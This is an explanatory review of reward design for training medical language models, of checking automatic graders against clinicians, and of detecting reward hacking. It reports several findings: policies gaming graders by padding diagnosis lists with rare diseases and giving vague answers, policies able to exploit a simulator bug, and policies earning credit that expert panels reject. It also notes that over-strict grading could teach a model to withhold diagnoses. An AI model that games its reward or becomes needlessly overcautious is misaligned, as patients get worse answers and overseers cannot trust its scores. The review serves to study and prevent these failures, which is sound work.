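Murphy and Saenz then added credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the hidden state. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one state is certain and highest when all states are equally likely:

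credit for a question = entropy before the answer − entropy after it

training reward = value of the decision − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total credit

The weight λ sets how much the credit counts. Suppose an emergency and a harmless condition are equally likely, and the answer to one question raises the probability of the emergency to 90%. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, a drop of about 0.37. With λ at 0.2, the question earns a credit of 0.07 and incurs a penalty of 0.03, so it is worth asking. Repeating the question earns no credit and incurs another penalty of 0.03.

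The credit favours dialogues that end with less uncertainty, but it does not separate the useful questions from the useless ones within a dialogue. GRPO still uses one total for each dialogue. When the credits are added up, the intermediate entropies cancel out, leaving only the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end.

A useful question can also increase a doctor's uncertainty. If a patient seems 90% likely to be fine and a test result raises the chance of an emergency to 50%, entropy goes up. The formula then gives negative credit to the question that led to the result, though it may be the most important one in the dialogue. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that entropy is an imperfect measure and suggest instead crediting a question for its chance of changing the best decision.

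### Higher average value, fewer questions

The researchers trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 simulated cases per task. They tested it on 60 new cases without the extra credit, so a model could score higher only by making better decisions or asking fewer questions. These are the diagnostic results:

| Training | Average value | Value on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
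|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Reward at the end only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| With credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

The two rows for trained models show averages over three training runs. When the model was rewarded only at the end, the average rose but high-risk value fell by more than a third. More than half of the 0.034 gain came from asking fewer questions, which saved about 0.02 per case, and the decisions themselves barely improved.

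The test set held only two high-risk cases, so the high-risk column illustrates what can happen but is not a reliable estimate. The 35 moderate cases are better evidence. The model produced at least one near-best dialogue in 12 tries for 26% of these cases before training, 38% after training with a reward at the end, and 67% after training with question credit. The overall gain from question credit is less certain, because the ranges of the three runs overlap.

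Question credit also did not teach the model to investigate properly. The model trained with credit asked 2.1 questions on average, whereas the best policy asks 3.9. On high-risk cases the model asked between 1.1 and 1.5, and its value on those cases was no better than before training. It does seem to have learnt to choose its few questions better.

### When the model asks too much

To encourage the model to ask more questions, Murphy and Saenz also trained questioning and deciding in separate phases. In one phase, the model could only ask questions and earned reward for evidence that revealed the hidden state. In the other, it could only decide, using the findings it had gathered.

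Partway through training, this version reached the best high-risk value, 0.248, and asked 4.4 questions per case. But the researchers picked that point by looking at the test cases, which biases the result upward. By the end of training, high-risk value had dropped to 0.158 and the model was asking 5.0 questions. The extra caution led to worse results for low-risk patients. When high-risk value was at 0.248, the share of low-risk cases with at least one near-best dialogue had already fallen from 48% to 4%.

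The dosing task shows how sensitive the number of questions is to λ. The best policy asks about 2.8 questions here:

| Weight of question credit (λ) | Average value | Questions per case | Dialogues with one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.022 | 2.76 | 74% |
| 0 | −0.012 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 0.03 | −0.010 | 1.24 | 93% |
| 0.1 | −0.036 | 2.67 | 62% |
| 0.2 | −0.091 | 4.10 | 31% |

With a credit weight of 0.2, the model asked 2.7 more questions per case than with no credit. The penalty for those questions was 0.081 and average value fell by 0.079, so they had almost no benefit. The same weight had left the model asking too few questions in the diagnostic task, so a team can't assume that a weight will work the same way in another task.

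As a rough rule, λ should be large enough that the credit for a useful question at least offsets the penalty for asking it. A useful question in the dosing task reduced entropy by about 0.33, so λ has to be at least 0.03 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.09. The researchers consider 0.1 the best-calibrated setting because it brought the average number of questions per dialogue close to the best policy's. That average is misleading because the model still asked most patients too few questions and the rest too many. If 62% of dialogues contained one question, the others must have averaged more than five.

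Scores on high-risk cases can also be misleading. With λ at 0.03, the model usually asked only one question, yet its value on the six cases with a high risk of clots reached 0.825, the best in the experiment. The dialogues showed that such results came from aggressive treatment based on little information, which suits a patient likely to form a clot but may harm one likely to bleed.

### Gaps left by worked examples

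Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning, so the researchers tested that order too. In the prescription task, they first trained the model on worked examples of careful questioning:

| Training | Average value | Value on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Worked examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then reward at the end only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
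| Then reward with question credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Training on the worked examples made the model more careful, which raised its value on high-risk cases but lowered its average value. Reinforcement learning then raised the average and lowered the high-risk value to below that of the untrained model. Credit for asking questions only delayed this decline. At an early checkpoint, the high-risk value was 0.205 with the credit and −0.007 without it. There were seven high-risk cases, and each version had only one training run.

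Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning can teach something that the worked examples mostly left out. The researchers removed 70% of the high-risk examples for the diagnostic task. The resulting model scored well on average (0.337) but poorly on high-risk cases (−0.285). It still chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled dialogues, and for each of the 14 high-risk test cases at least one dialogue in 12 was close to the best policy, so there were good dialogues for reinforcement learning to reward.

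Reinforcement learning with question credit raised the high-risk value to 0.092, so the model made fewer of the worst mistakes. But it produced a near-best dialogue for only 14% of high-risk cases, down from 100%, and asked an average of 1.4 questions in those cases. Training questions and decisions separately gave a high-risk value of 0.040 and near-best dialogues for 36% of high-risk cases, but the model asked low-risk patients too many questions. When the researchers removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment.

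If a team finds such a gap, adding the missing cases to the worked examples is probably a safer first step than hoping reinforcement learning will fill it. These results come from one small model and invented cases, and no clinical expert validated the values assigned to the decisions. The simulator also answers every question truthfully and exactly, unlike real patients.

### Simulated patients who answer in words

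A language model can play the patient instead. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DoctorAgent-RL this way in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They turned real Chinese medical consultations into hidden patient profiles and translated them into English. The patient model has 7 billion parameters and reveals details when the doctor model asks for them. Each training dialogue has a random limit of 2 to 10 turns, and the doctor model sees how many remain.

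The reward adds up several parts:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and advice that match the reference | Up to 5 each |
| A question the patient answers | +1 |
| A question the patient refuses to answer | −2 |
| A question in the wrong format | −2 |
| No diagnosis within the limit | −5 |

Murphy and Saenz penalize every question, whereas this reward adds a point for every answered one, useful or not. A model that asks nine answered questions and half-matches the diagnosis and advice therefore earns 14 points (9 + 5), more than the 12 (2 + 10) earned by a model that gets both exactly right after two questions. Only the turn limit stops a model from collecting points indefinitely.

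The match depends on shared words. Feng and colleagues chose a fixed rule to prevent reward hacking, but shared words are a crude measure of whether a diagnosis is correct. If the correct answer were "type 2 diabetes", "type 1 diabetes" would earn 3.3 of the 5 points because two of its three words match. "Heart attack" would earn nothing for a case of "myocardial infarction", even though the terms mean the same thing, because they have no words in common.

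DoctorAgent-RL still scored higher than the other models tested, including GPT-4o, with an average of 53.9 out of 100 for diagnosis and advice. The score was 6.5% lower without reinforcement learning and 5.5% lower without the earlier training on worked examples. The model trained only on worked examples asked the most questions but scored lower than the full model, so asking more questions was not enough by itself. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to better questioning, but they did not train a version without the points for answered questions, so it is unknown how much those points contributed.

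They also tested the model on real patients, which is rare in this field. It named the exact condition for 14 of 20 people, or 70%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%, and they did not test any other model on the same patients.

#### Patients who hold things back

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases, with another copy of the same model playing the patients. Some patients give one-word answers, while others play down their symptoms or resist advice to go to hospital. If the doctor model asks several questions at once, the patient answers only the first.

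One patient, Wendi, has swollen lips and says she takes "a blood pressure pill". She names it only if the model asks exactly which one, not if it asks a general question about her medical history. The right diagnosis depends on that answer, because the pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago and which can cause dangerous swelling.

After each consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the conversation and the model's notes. Management counts for a third of the positive score, diagnosis for two-ninths, and history-taking, communication, documentation and conversational style for one-ninth each. The total runs from 0 to 3, and penalties can remove up to 3 points. In cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the model loses 2 points for missing a critical question and 3 for missing a danger sign.

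The reward doesn't penalize extra questions until turn 30, after which the penalty grows from 0.1 to 1.0 at turn 40. Liévin and colleagues added the penalty because the model otherwise worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms. With this reward, the typical consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training, whereas consultation length collapsed in the smaller simulator. Rewarding history-taking directly and starting the penalty late probably both contributed, but no experiment separated their effects.

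On 200 new cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the model missed a critical question in 65.5% of cases before training and 43.5% after, and missed a danger sign in 45.5% before and 31.5% after. It underestimated the urgency about as often as before (4.0% before and 4.5% after). The grader used in training also scored this test, so part of the gain could come from the model learning what that grader scores highly.

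Doctors provided more independent evidence by comparing 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had produced each. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of pairs and judged nearly all the simulated conversations realistic. On AgentClinic, a separate diagnostic test with different simulated patients, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one set of cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another, but either gain could be due to chance. Cancer specialists who reviewed other consultations noticed that the trained model often asked several questions in one turn, which could overwhelm a patient who has just heard that she may have cancer.

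### Simulated tests

A doctor can also gather evidence by ordering tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in pathology, where specialists diagnose disease from tissue samples. The paper's model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, ranks possible diseases by likelihood and requests tests to distinguish them. It then receives test results and makes a final diagnosis.

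The reward depends on where the correct disease appears in the list:

reward = e^(−position ÷ τ) ÷ sum of the same term for every position in the list

The setting τ controls how sharply the reward falls from one position to the next. In the first round τ is 0.8, so in a list of three diseases the correct one earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. After the test results arrive, τ rises to 1.5, and the correct disease earns only 0.56 in first place on a list of three. A list containing only the correct disease always earns 1, so the higher τ gives the model a stronger incentive to shorten its list.

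A language model acting as grader adds 0.1 if the requested tests could separate the listed diseases. It subtracts 0.3 for two tricks that the policy used in training: adding rare diseases to every list in case one was right, and giving descriptions vague enough to fit many diseases. To catch vague answers, the grader compares each diagnosis with similar diseases that the original pathologists considered, and counts the diagnosis as too vague if it fits most of them.

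The researchers built a simulator called RAGES to supply test results. It reuses the real result if the case report contains one. Otherwise, a language model that knows the true diagnosis writes a plausible result, using a table of more than 24,000 links between diseases and tissue markers. About 84.8% of the simulated results were correct, compared with 80.2% without the real results and the table. Roughly one result in seven was still wrong, and a policy could learn from those errors too.

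The trained model, which has 7 billion parameters, included the correct disease in its first list in 64.8% of cases and got the final diagnosis right in 38.2%. A version of the same size trained only on worked examples scored 49.6% and 30.1%. A version trained with a simple reward of 1 for including the correct disease and 0 otherwise did almost as well on the first list, at 62.4%, but got only 31.4% of final diagnoses right. Its lists were also longer, with 9.6 diseases on average instead of 7.4. Three of the four larger general models did better on the final diagnosis, at up to 48.2%, so the small model was better at suggesting possible diseases than at choosing between them.

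Hua and colleagues prepared the test results in advance, so the model's requests did not determine what it saw next during training. The model earned the 0.1 bonus for tests that the grader rated as useful, whether or not they would have led to the right diagnosis. The experiments don't show how much the bonus contributed.

### Records and a hard safety rule

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) simulates an emergency department through its records. A model has 195 tasks to complete and 24 tools for work such as searching records, ordering treatment and transferring patients. The reward is the share of a task's criteria that the model meets, but it drops to 0 if the model fails any criterion marked as critical for safety. A model that meets ten of eleven criteria therefore earns 0.91 if the one it missed is not marked as critical, and 0 if it is. Under a weighted sum, the model could make up for a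 dangerous mistake by meeting other criteria.

Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion in 24.8% of attempts at these tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 12.6%. Claude had at least one safety-critical failure in 27.5% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. On tasks with many linked steps, Claude succeeded 1.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 0%. These attempts often failed because the model missed one check in otherwise competent work.

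Nobody has yet trained a model in HealthCraft, and Dent warns that its reward isn't ready for that. Many early tasks called for action, so he added ten in which the right choice is to hold back. Models met 92.9% of the criteria in a small trial of these tasks. A policy could earn most of the reward on them by avoiding a few familiar mistakes, without learning when treatment is appropriate. Models still made dangerous errors in the trial. In two of six attempts, a model gave a clot-dissolving drug to a patient whose speech problem came from low blood sugar.

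The safety rule would also leave GRPO with nothing to learn from when every attempt in a group fails at least one critical criterion, even if one attempt was much safer than the rest. This could happen often on the tasks with many linked steps. Dent proposes comparing the hard rule with a softer one before anyone trains on it.

Faults in the simulator also affect rewards. Fixing six software bugs raised GPT-5.4's average reward from 0.264 to 0.546 and lowered Claude's from 0.730 to 0.634. One bug marked a patient's transfer as complete before the record showed that the receiving hospital had agreed to it. A policy trained on the faulty version could have learnt to rely on this bug.

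Patients in HealthCraft also stay the same while the model works, so someone with a severe infection doesn't deteriorate during a long search through the records. The reward has no penalty for delay like the 0.03 deducted per question in the simpler tasks. Training there therefore gives a policy no incentive to treat that patient before it finishes searching.

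## Validating the automatic grader against clinicians

A team should compare its grader with clinicians before training starts. Published comparisons seem to contradict each other. Some graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree among themselves, while others do barely better than chance. Much of the difference comes from what the grader judges and how the researchers measured agreement.

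### How to run the comparison

The responses used to compare the grader with clinicians should resemble those the policy will write. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a grader agreed with trained annotators on 3,685 of 3,864 rubric items (95.4%), but every response came from the same model, and the paper limits its conclusion to similar outputs. A policy's answers also change during training, sometimes growing to several times their original length. A team could therefore include answers from a short trial run, along with some good answers from which a clinician has deleted the key advice.

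Several clinicians then mark the responses without knowing which model wrote them, what the grader decided or what their colleagues decided. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* drew three cases for each of 53 diseases. Three senior physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics marked the 159 responses, and their majority verdict became the reference. The plan for *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) adds three precautions: physicians see the same material as the grader, the grader finishes marking before anyone opens the physicians' files, and the comparison covers only criteria worded identically for both.

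The team should first report how well the clinicians agree with one another. When two physicians marked the same 911 items for *JHealthBench-L*, they agreed on only 75.6%.

Results for each criterion are more useful than one overall figure. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. For each criterion, they searched for a short extra instruction that brought their own grader's scores closer to physicians' scores. The researchers used 80 of the 110 physician-rated cases for tuning and kept 30 to check the result, because testing a grader on the cases used to tune it overstates how well it performs.

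*mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) warns that HealthBench's public set of human judgements covers the same prompts as HealthBench Consensus. A team can therefore easily make the mistake of choosing its grader with these judgements and then reporting a score on HealthBench Consensus, which uses the same prompts twice.

### What the agreement figures mean

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the clinician match. Suppose a physician marks 100 criteria and finds 77 met, the same proportion as in HealthBench's human judgements:

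| Physician's verdict | Grader says "met" | Grader says "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Met (77) | 70 | 7 |
| Not met (23) | 7 | 16 |

In the example, the grader and the physician agree on 86 of 100 criteria, but a useless grader that always returned "met" would agree on 77. *MAM-AI* (2026), which compared five graders with physicians on 6,853 of the HealthBench judgements, therefore reports results separately for met and unmet criteria. The example grader correctly labels 91% of the met criteria but only 70% of the unmet ones. It makes seven misses, in which it marks an unmet criterion as met, and seven false alarms, in which it marks a met criterion as unmet.

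Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here each rater marks 77% of the criteria as "met". They would agree by chance on 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23, or about 65% of the criteria. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.60. The grader that always marks "met" has a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on which clinician supplies the reference. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two physicians marked 100 answers to questions about health records, including an unusually large number of borderline ones. One accepted 13% as correct and the other 26%. The grader accepted 14%, so its kappa was 0.96 with the stricter physician and 0.57 with the more lenient one. The lenient physician gave credit for one answer that named only one of the five cancer screenings the patient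 needed. A team has to decide whether such an answer should pass before it can say which kappa matters.

For a grader that gives scores, the AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose two complete answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incomplete ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The complete answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from every score would leave the AUC unchanged, so it measures how well the grader tells good answers from bad ones, regardless of how strict the grader is.

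GRPO compares answers with one another, so it needs a grader that can rank them reliably. In *DischargeBench* (2026), physicians and automatic graders agreed closely on the general level of quality, giving most simulated conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5. But the correlation between their rankings was only about 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The physicians couldn't rank the conversations reliably either. A reward built from those scores would be mostly noise.

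### Spotting what an answer leaves out

Omissions are hard to grade because every sentence in the answer may be true. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders could tell complete answers from incomplete ones. It tried three language models with three kinds of rubric: a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist for each question. The test data were 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, each with clinicians' list of what it left out, and 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

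Apart from one checklist result, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66. On the 540 answers, it was at most 0.56. Clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones, so the graders would save them almost no work. A grader with extra biomedical training did no better than the general models.

Giving the graders marked examples mostly made them stricter. On the five-point scale, GPT-5 Mini caught 68% of the incomplete HealthBench answers without examples and 84% with them, but its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The paper's other figures imply that the share of complete answers the model wrongly flagged rose from about 37% to 66%.

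The checklist seemed to work much better on HealthBench, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, but this result is circular. HealthBench includes physicians' criteria for each conversation, but not physicians' verdicts on the answers in this study. DeLucia and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 mark each answer against the criteria, and treated an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of them. In the checklist method, another language model then marked the same answer against the same criteria. The high AUC shows that language models give similar marks when they use the same checklist, but it doesn't show whether clinicians would agree with those marks.

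On the 540 answers, where clinicians had identified the omissions themselves, the checklist's AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. For these answers, the graders also had to write the checklists, which is harder. DeLucia and colleagues exclude the circular result from their conclusions, but their other HealthBench figures, including the 0.66, rely on the same GPT-4.1 labels. The 540 answers are therefore the better evidence about clinicians.

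Even when a grader and the reference both marked an answer incomplete, they often gave different reasons for what was missing. Of 8,725 such cases, the reasons matched fully in 24.6%, overlapped partly in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, one of the graders, also compared the reasons.

In one example, a clinician faulted an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy for not warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The automatic grader faulted it for not listing symptoms that should make the woman stop and conditions that make lifting unsafe. Because the verdicts agree, a validation study would count this as a success. But a policy trained with this grader would learn to add the symptoms and conditions, and its answers would still lack the clinician's warning.

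These graders mostly had to judge answers without being told what a good one should contain, which is harder than checking an answer against a criterion that a physician has already written. The results are therefore most worrying for rewards that use no rubric, or one that a language model wrote without a reference answer.

### Too lenient in one study, too strict in another

Two studies from July 2026, both by the physician Koyar Afrasyab, tested how well graders recognise overconfident answers. For the first, Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four models answered each one, and four graders judged whether the 200 responses dealt properly with the gap. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab marked 50 of the responses without seeing the model names or the graders' verdicts:

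| Who marked the 50 responses | Share judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Stricter independent clinician | 52% |
| More lenient independent clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four graders were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Combining the graders didn't solve the problem, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 responses that all four accepted. Some test cases were also poor. Of the 33 distinct messages in the test, 14 were still answerable after the cut, and seven asked for rewriting or administrative work.

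The second study found a grader that was too strict. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to detect definite diagnoses or plans given without enough information. Three physicians reviewed 72 responses from situations likely to produce unsafe answers. They could judge 66 of them, and the majority called six unsafe:

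| Physicians' verdict | Grader says "unsafe" | Grader says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (6) | 6 | 0 |
| Safe (60) | 27 | 33 |

The grader caught all six unsafe responses, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 61%. It cleared only 55% of the safe responses, and 27 of the 33 responses it flagged were safe. On another set of 120 responses, it flagged 44% as unsafe, while the physicians flagged 6.7%.

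A second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, was far less strict. Of the 3,534 responses that both models graded, GPT-5.4-nano alone called 1,147 unsafe and Sonnet alone called 15 unsafe. Clinicians reviewed another 90 responses, chosen to include many of these disagreements. Two of the clinicians sided with Sonnet on all 46 disputed responses that they could judge. Afrasyab excluded a third physician's marks because the physician called 87.8% of this set unsafe, compared with 5.8% of the first set, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90 responses. Nobody knows how many unsafe answers Sonnet misses, because it graded only one response that the physicians judged unsafe in the first set of 72.

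The two studies can both be right because they used different graders and asked them different questions. In the missing-information study, a response passed if it did any one of three things: acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. The second study's methods section can be read the other way round, so that failing to state uncertainty clearly, or failing to ask for necessary information, is enough to make a response unsafe. (Its introduction gives a narrower definition.)

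The reply "This is probably a sprain, but I can't be sure, so rest it for a week" would pass in the first study because it expresses uncertainty, but could count as unsafe in the second because it asks nothing. The clinicians' standards also differed. The two independent clinicians objected to 48% and 30% of the responses in the first study, whereas the majority objected to less than 10% in each of the second study's two sets above. Leniency therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the reference together. A team has to validate the exact grader and prompt it will use, and repeat the validation if it changes either.

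Afrasyab selected the 72 responses by what information was missing and how the models had been prompted, without looking at any grader's verdict. A sample of only flagged answers would have left out any unsafe answers the grader missed. The sample also needs enough unsafe answers. If a grader catches 29 out of 29, a team can be 95% confident that it catches more than 90% of answers like those. When 5% of answers are unsafe, a random sample would need about 580 responses to include 29 unsafe ones, so it makes sense to seek out difficult cases.

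### Tasks on which graders do well

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies up to February 2026 and summarised agreement with experts in some of them:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These figures are much better than DeLucia and colleagues' results, but they come from a small share of the 134 studies, and researchers may be less likely to publish when their grader does badly.

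Agreement tends to be higher when the task is narrow, the criteria are explicit and the grader has something to check the answer against. In one study, graders checked 13,290 separate statements from summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89%. For mental health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective, agreement was 73%. Narrow tasks can still be hard, and agreement was lowest, at 66%, when graders had to decide whether a medical term was a correct match, too broad, too narrow or unrelated.

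The review also describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time, so a generous definition of agreement can hide a weak grader. Another grader's kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. During training, a policy will also produce answers unlike those in the validation set, and the grader may be much less accurate on them.

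*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* shows how well automatic graders can do under favourable conditions. Five models answered 3,800 questions from medical flashcards, each with one blank to fill. Ten physicians marked the answers using a reference answer, and nine language models marked the same answers under the same medical criteria.

On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 against their majority verdict. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 against the majority of their nine colleagues. The weakest grader, Gemma 3 4B, reached only 0.327. A vote among five graders raised the best result by just 0.001.

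Grading a fill-in-the-blank flashcard takes much less judgement than deciding whether a response covers everything a worried patient might need to hear. A team can reduce the judgement its own grader needs by putting the correct dose or the required referral into the criterion, and by splitting a vague criterion into parts that the grader can check. If the grader still disagrees with clinicians on a criterion much more than clinicians disagree with each other, that criterion shouldn't be part of the reward.

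Automatic graders also don't reliably identify the cases that need a human. Physicians in the German study could decline to judge an answer outside their expertise, and the median physician declined 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine automatic graders declined at most 0.51% of the time, and two of the strongest never did.

### Graders that favour related models

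Five of the graders in the German study had also written answers. Four of them marked their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points higher than graders from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers 4.4 points lower. In five of six further comparisons, graders also gave higher marks to a related model's answers, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

The missing-information study found a similar pattern across providers. GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own responses, while the other three graders accepted an average of 70%. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab still found a gap of about 11 points, though for GPT-5.5 alone it could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 appeared to be the second-safest of the four models when it was the only grader, but came third when only the other providers' graders marked each model. The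 study had one model per provider, so it can't show whether graders favour their provider's models or a familiar style.

A fixed bonus that a grader gives to related models would cancel out in GRPO, because every answer in a group comes from the same policy. The bonus still distorts comparisons between models from different providers. Li and colleagues warn that a grader may overlook errors that its own model family tends to make. A policy from that family would then earn full reward despite making those errors, and GRPO does not cancel this effect. A grader from another provider is therefore a sensible choice, at least for the final test.

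### What false alarms do to a screen and to a reward

Even a fairly accurate grader raises mostly false alarms when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and the grader is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers:

| Answers | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe | 45 | 5 |
| 950 safe | 95 | 855 |
| Total | 140 | 860 |

Of the 140 alarms, 95 (about two thirds) are false. Raw agreement is 90%, but a grader that passed every answer would reach 95% and catch no unsafe answers. As the policy gets safer, a larger share of the grader's alarms are false. If training reduces the share of unsafe answers to 1%, the same grader raises nine true alarms and 99 false ones.

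This can be acceptable for a safety screen that sends flagged answers to a clinician. Reading 140 answers to find 45 unsafe ones is much quicker than reading all 1,000, although the screen misses five unsafe answers. At the accuracy measured for GPT-5.4-nano, the clinician would have to read nearly 480 answers. If the screen instead blocks flagged answers automatically, every false alarm deprives a patient of a good answer.

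When the same verdicts serve as a reward, nobody reviews the alarms before they change the policy. If the errors are random, training can still work, because the grader is nine times as likely to flag an unsafe answer as a safe one. The false alarms then mostly add noise, though a lot of it. If unsafe answers and grader errors occur independently, 44% of groups of 16 answers contain no unsafe answer. About four in five of those groups contain at least one false alarm, so their updates are based entirely on the grader's mistakes.

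Grader errors usually follow a pattern, which makes them worse than random errors. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 64% of ordinary answers to cases that contained all the necessary information, where a doctor would normally want a definite diagnosis. A policy trained on those grades could learn to stop giving diagnoses.

Afrasyab's study shows that this kind of caution can reduce diagnostic accuracy, although the study changed the models' instructions rather than training them. When models had to assess whether they had enough evidence, the rate of answers that GPT-5.4-nano classified as unsafe fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. However, on 330 cases with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, they fell from 75% to 17%. Another language model graded the diagnoses, and clinicians have not checked its grades.

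Misses that follow a pattern are even more dangerous, because the policy keeps earning reward for a type of unsafe answer and can learn to produce more of it. Before training, a clinician should therefore read the misses and the false alarms separately and look for what the answers in each group have in common. GPT-5.4-nano would be a poor source of reward, though it might be a reasonable screen for a clinic with time to review its many alarms.

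## Detecting reward hacking during training

A policy's answers change as it trains, so a grader whose scores were close to clinicians' scores at the start may be much less accurate later. The reward curve can't show this, because it plots the same grader's scores. A team therefore needs a second score that has no influence on training, measured at regular checkpoints (saved copies of the policy).

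### The same rubrics with different graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, tested what happens without such a score. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They ran the training twice for each subject, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and widely used for this job, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

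A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policies' answers to new prompts. None of the three had been used in training. The panel used the same rubrics and scoring formula as the training graders, so any difference in score comes from how the graders judged the answers.

When grading the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. GPT-4o-mini gave credit where the panel did not on 10.3% of criteria, about twice as often as GPT-OSS-120B (4.8%).

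### The exploitation rate

Reward can rise because answers improve or because the policy benefits from the grader's mistakes. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which the grader marks as met now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

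Suppose the grader newly credits ten criteria at step 50:

| Panel's verdict | Criteria | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 4 | 10 |
| They disagree | 2 | 4 |
| All three reject | 4 | 6 |

The exploitation rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. It would be 40% if every criterion had the same weight. The estimate is conservative because the two criteria on which the panel disagrees don't count as errors.

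The rate rose during training under the weak grader but not under the strong one:

| Training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong grader | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for items that every panel member judged to be missing. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points, so using a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

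Measured by rubrics, training with the weak grader still improved the medical policy overall. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't finding new ways to exploit the grader. The policy writes new answers at every checkpoint, so the grader newly credits some criteria through random error. Once real improvement slows, those errors make up a larger share of the new credit. Whether the cause is new exploits or random error, the reward is rising without much improvement in the answers.

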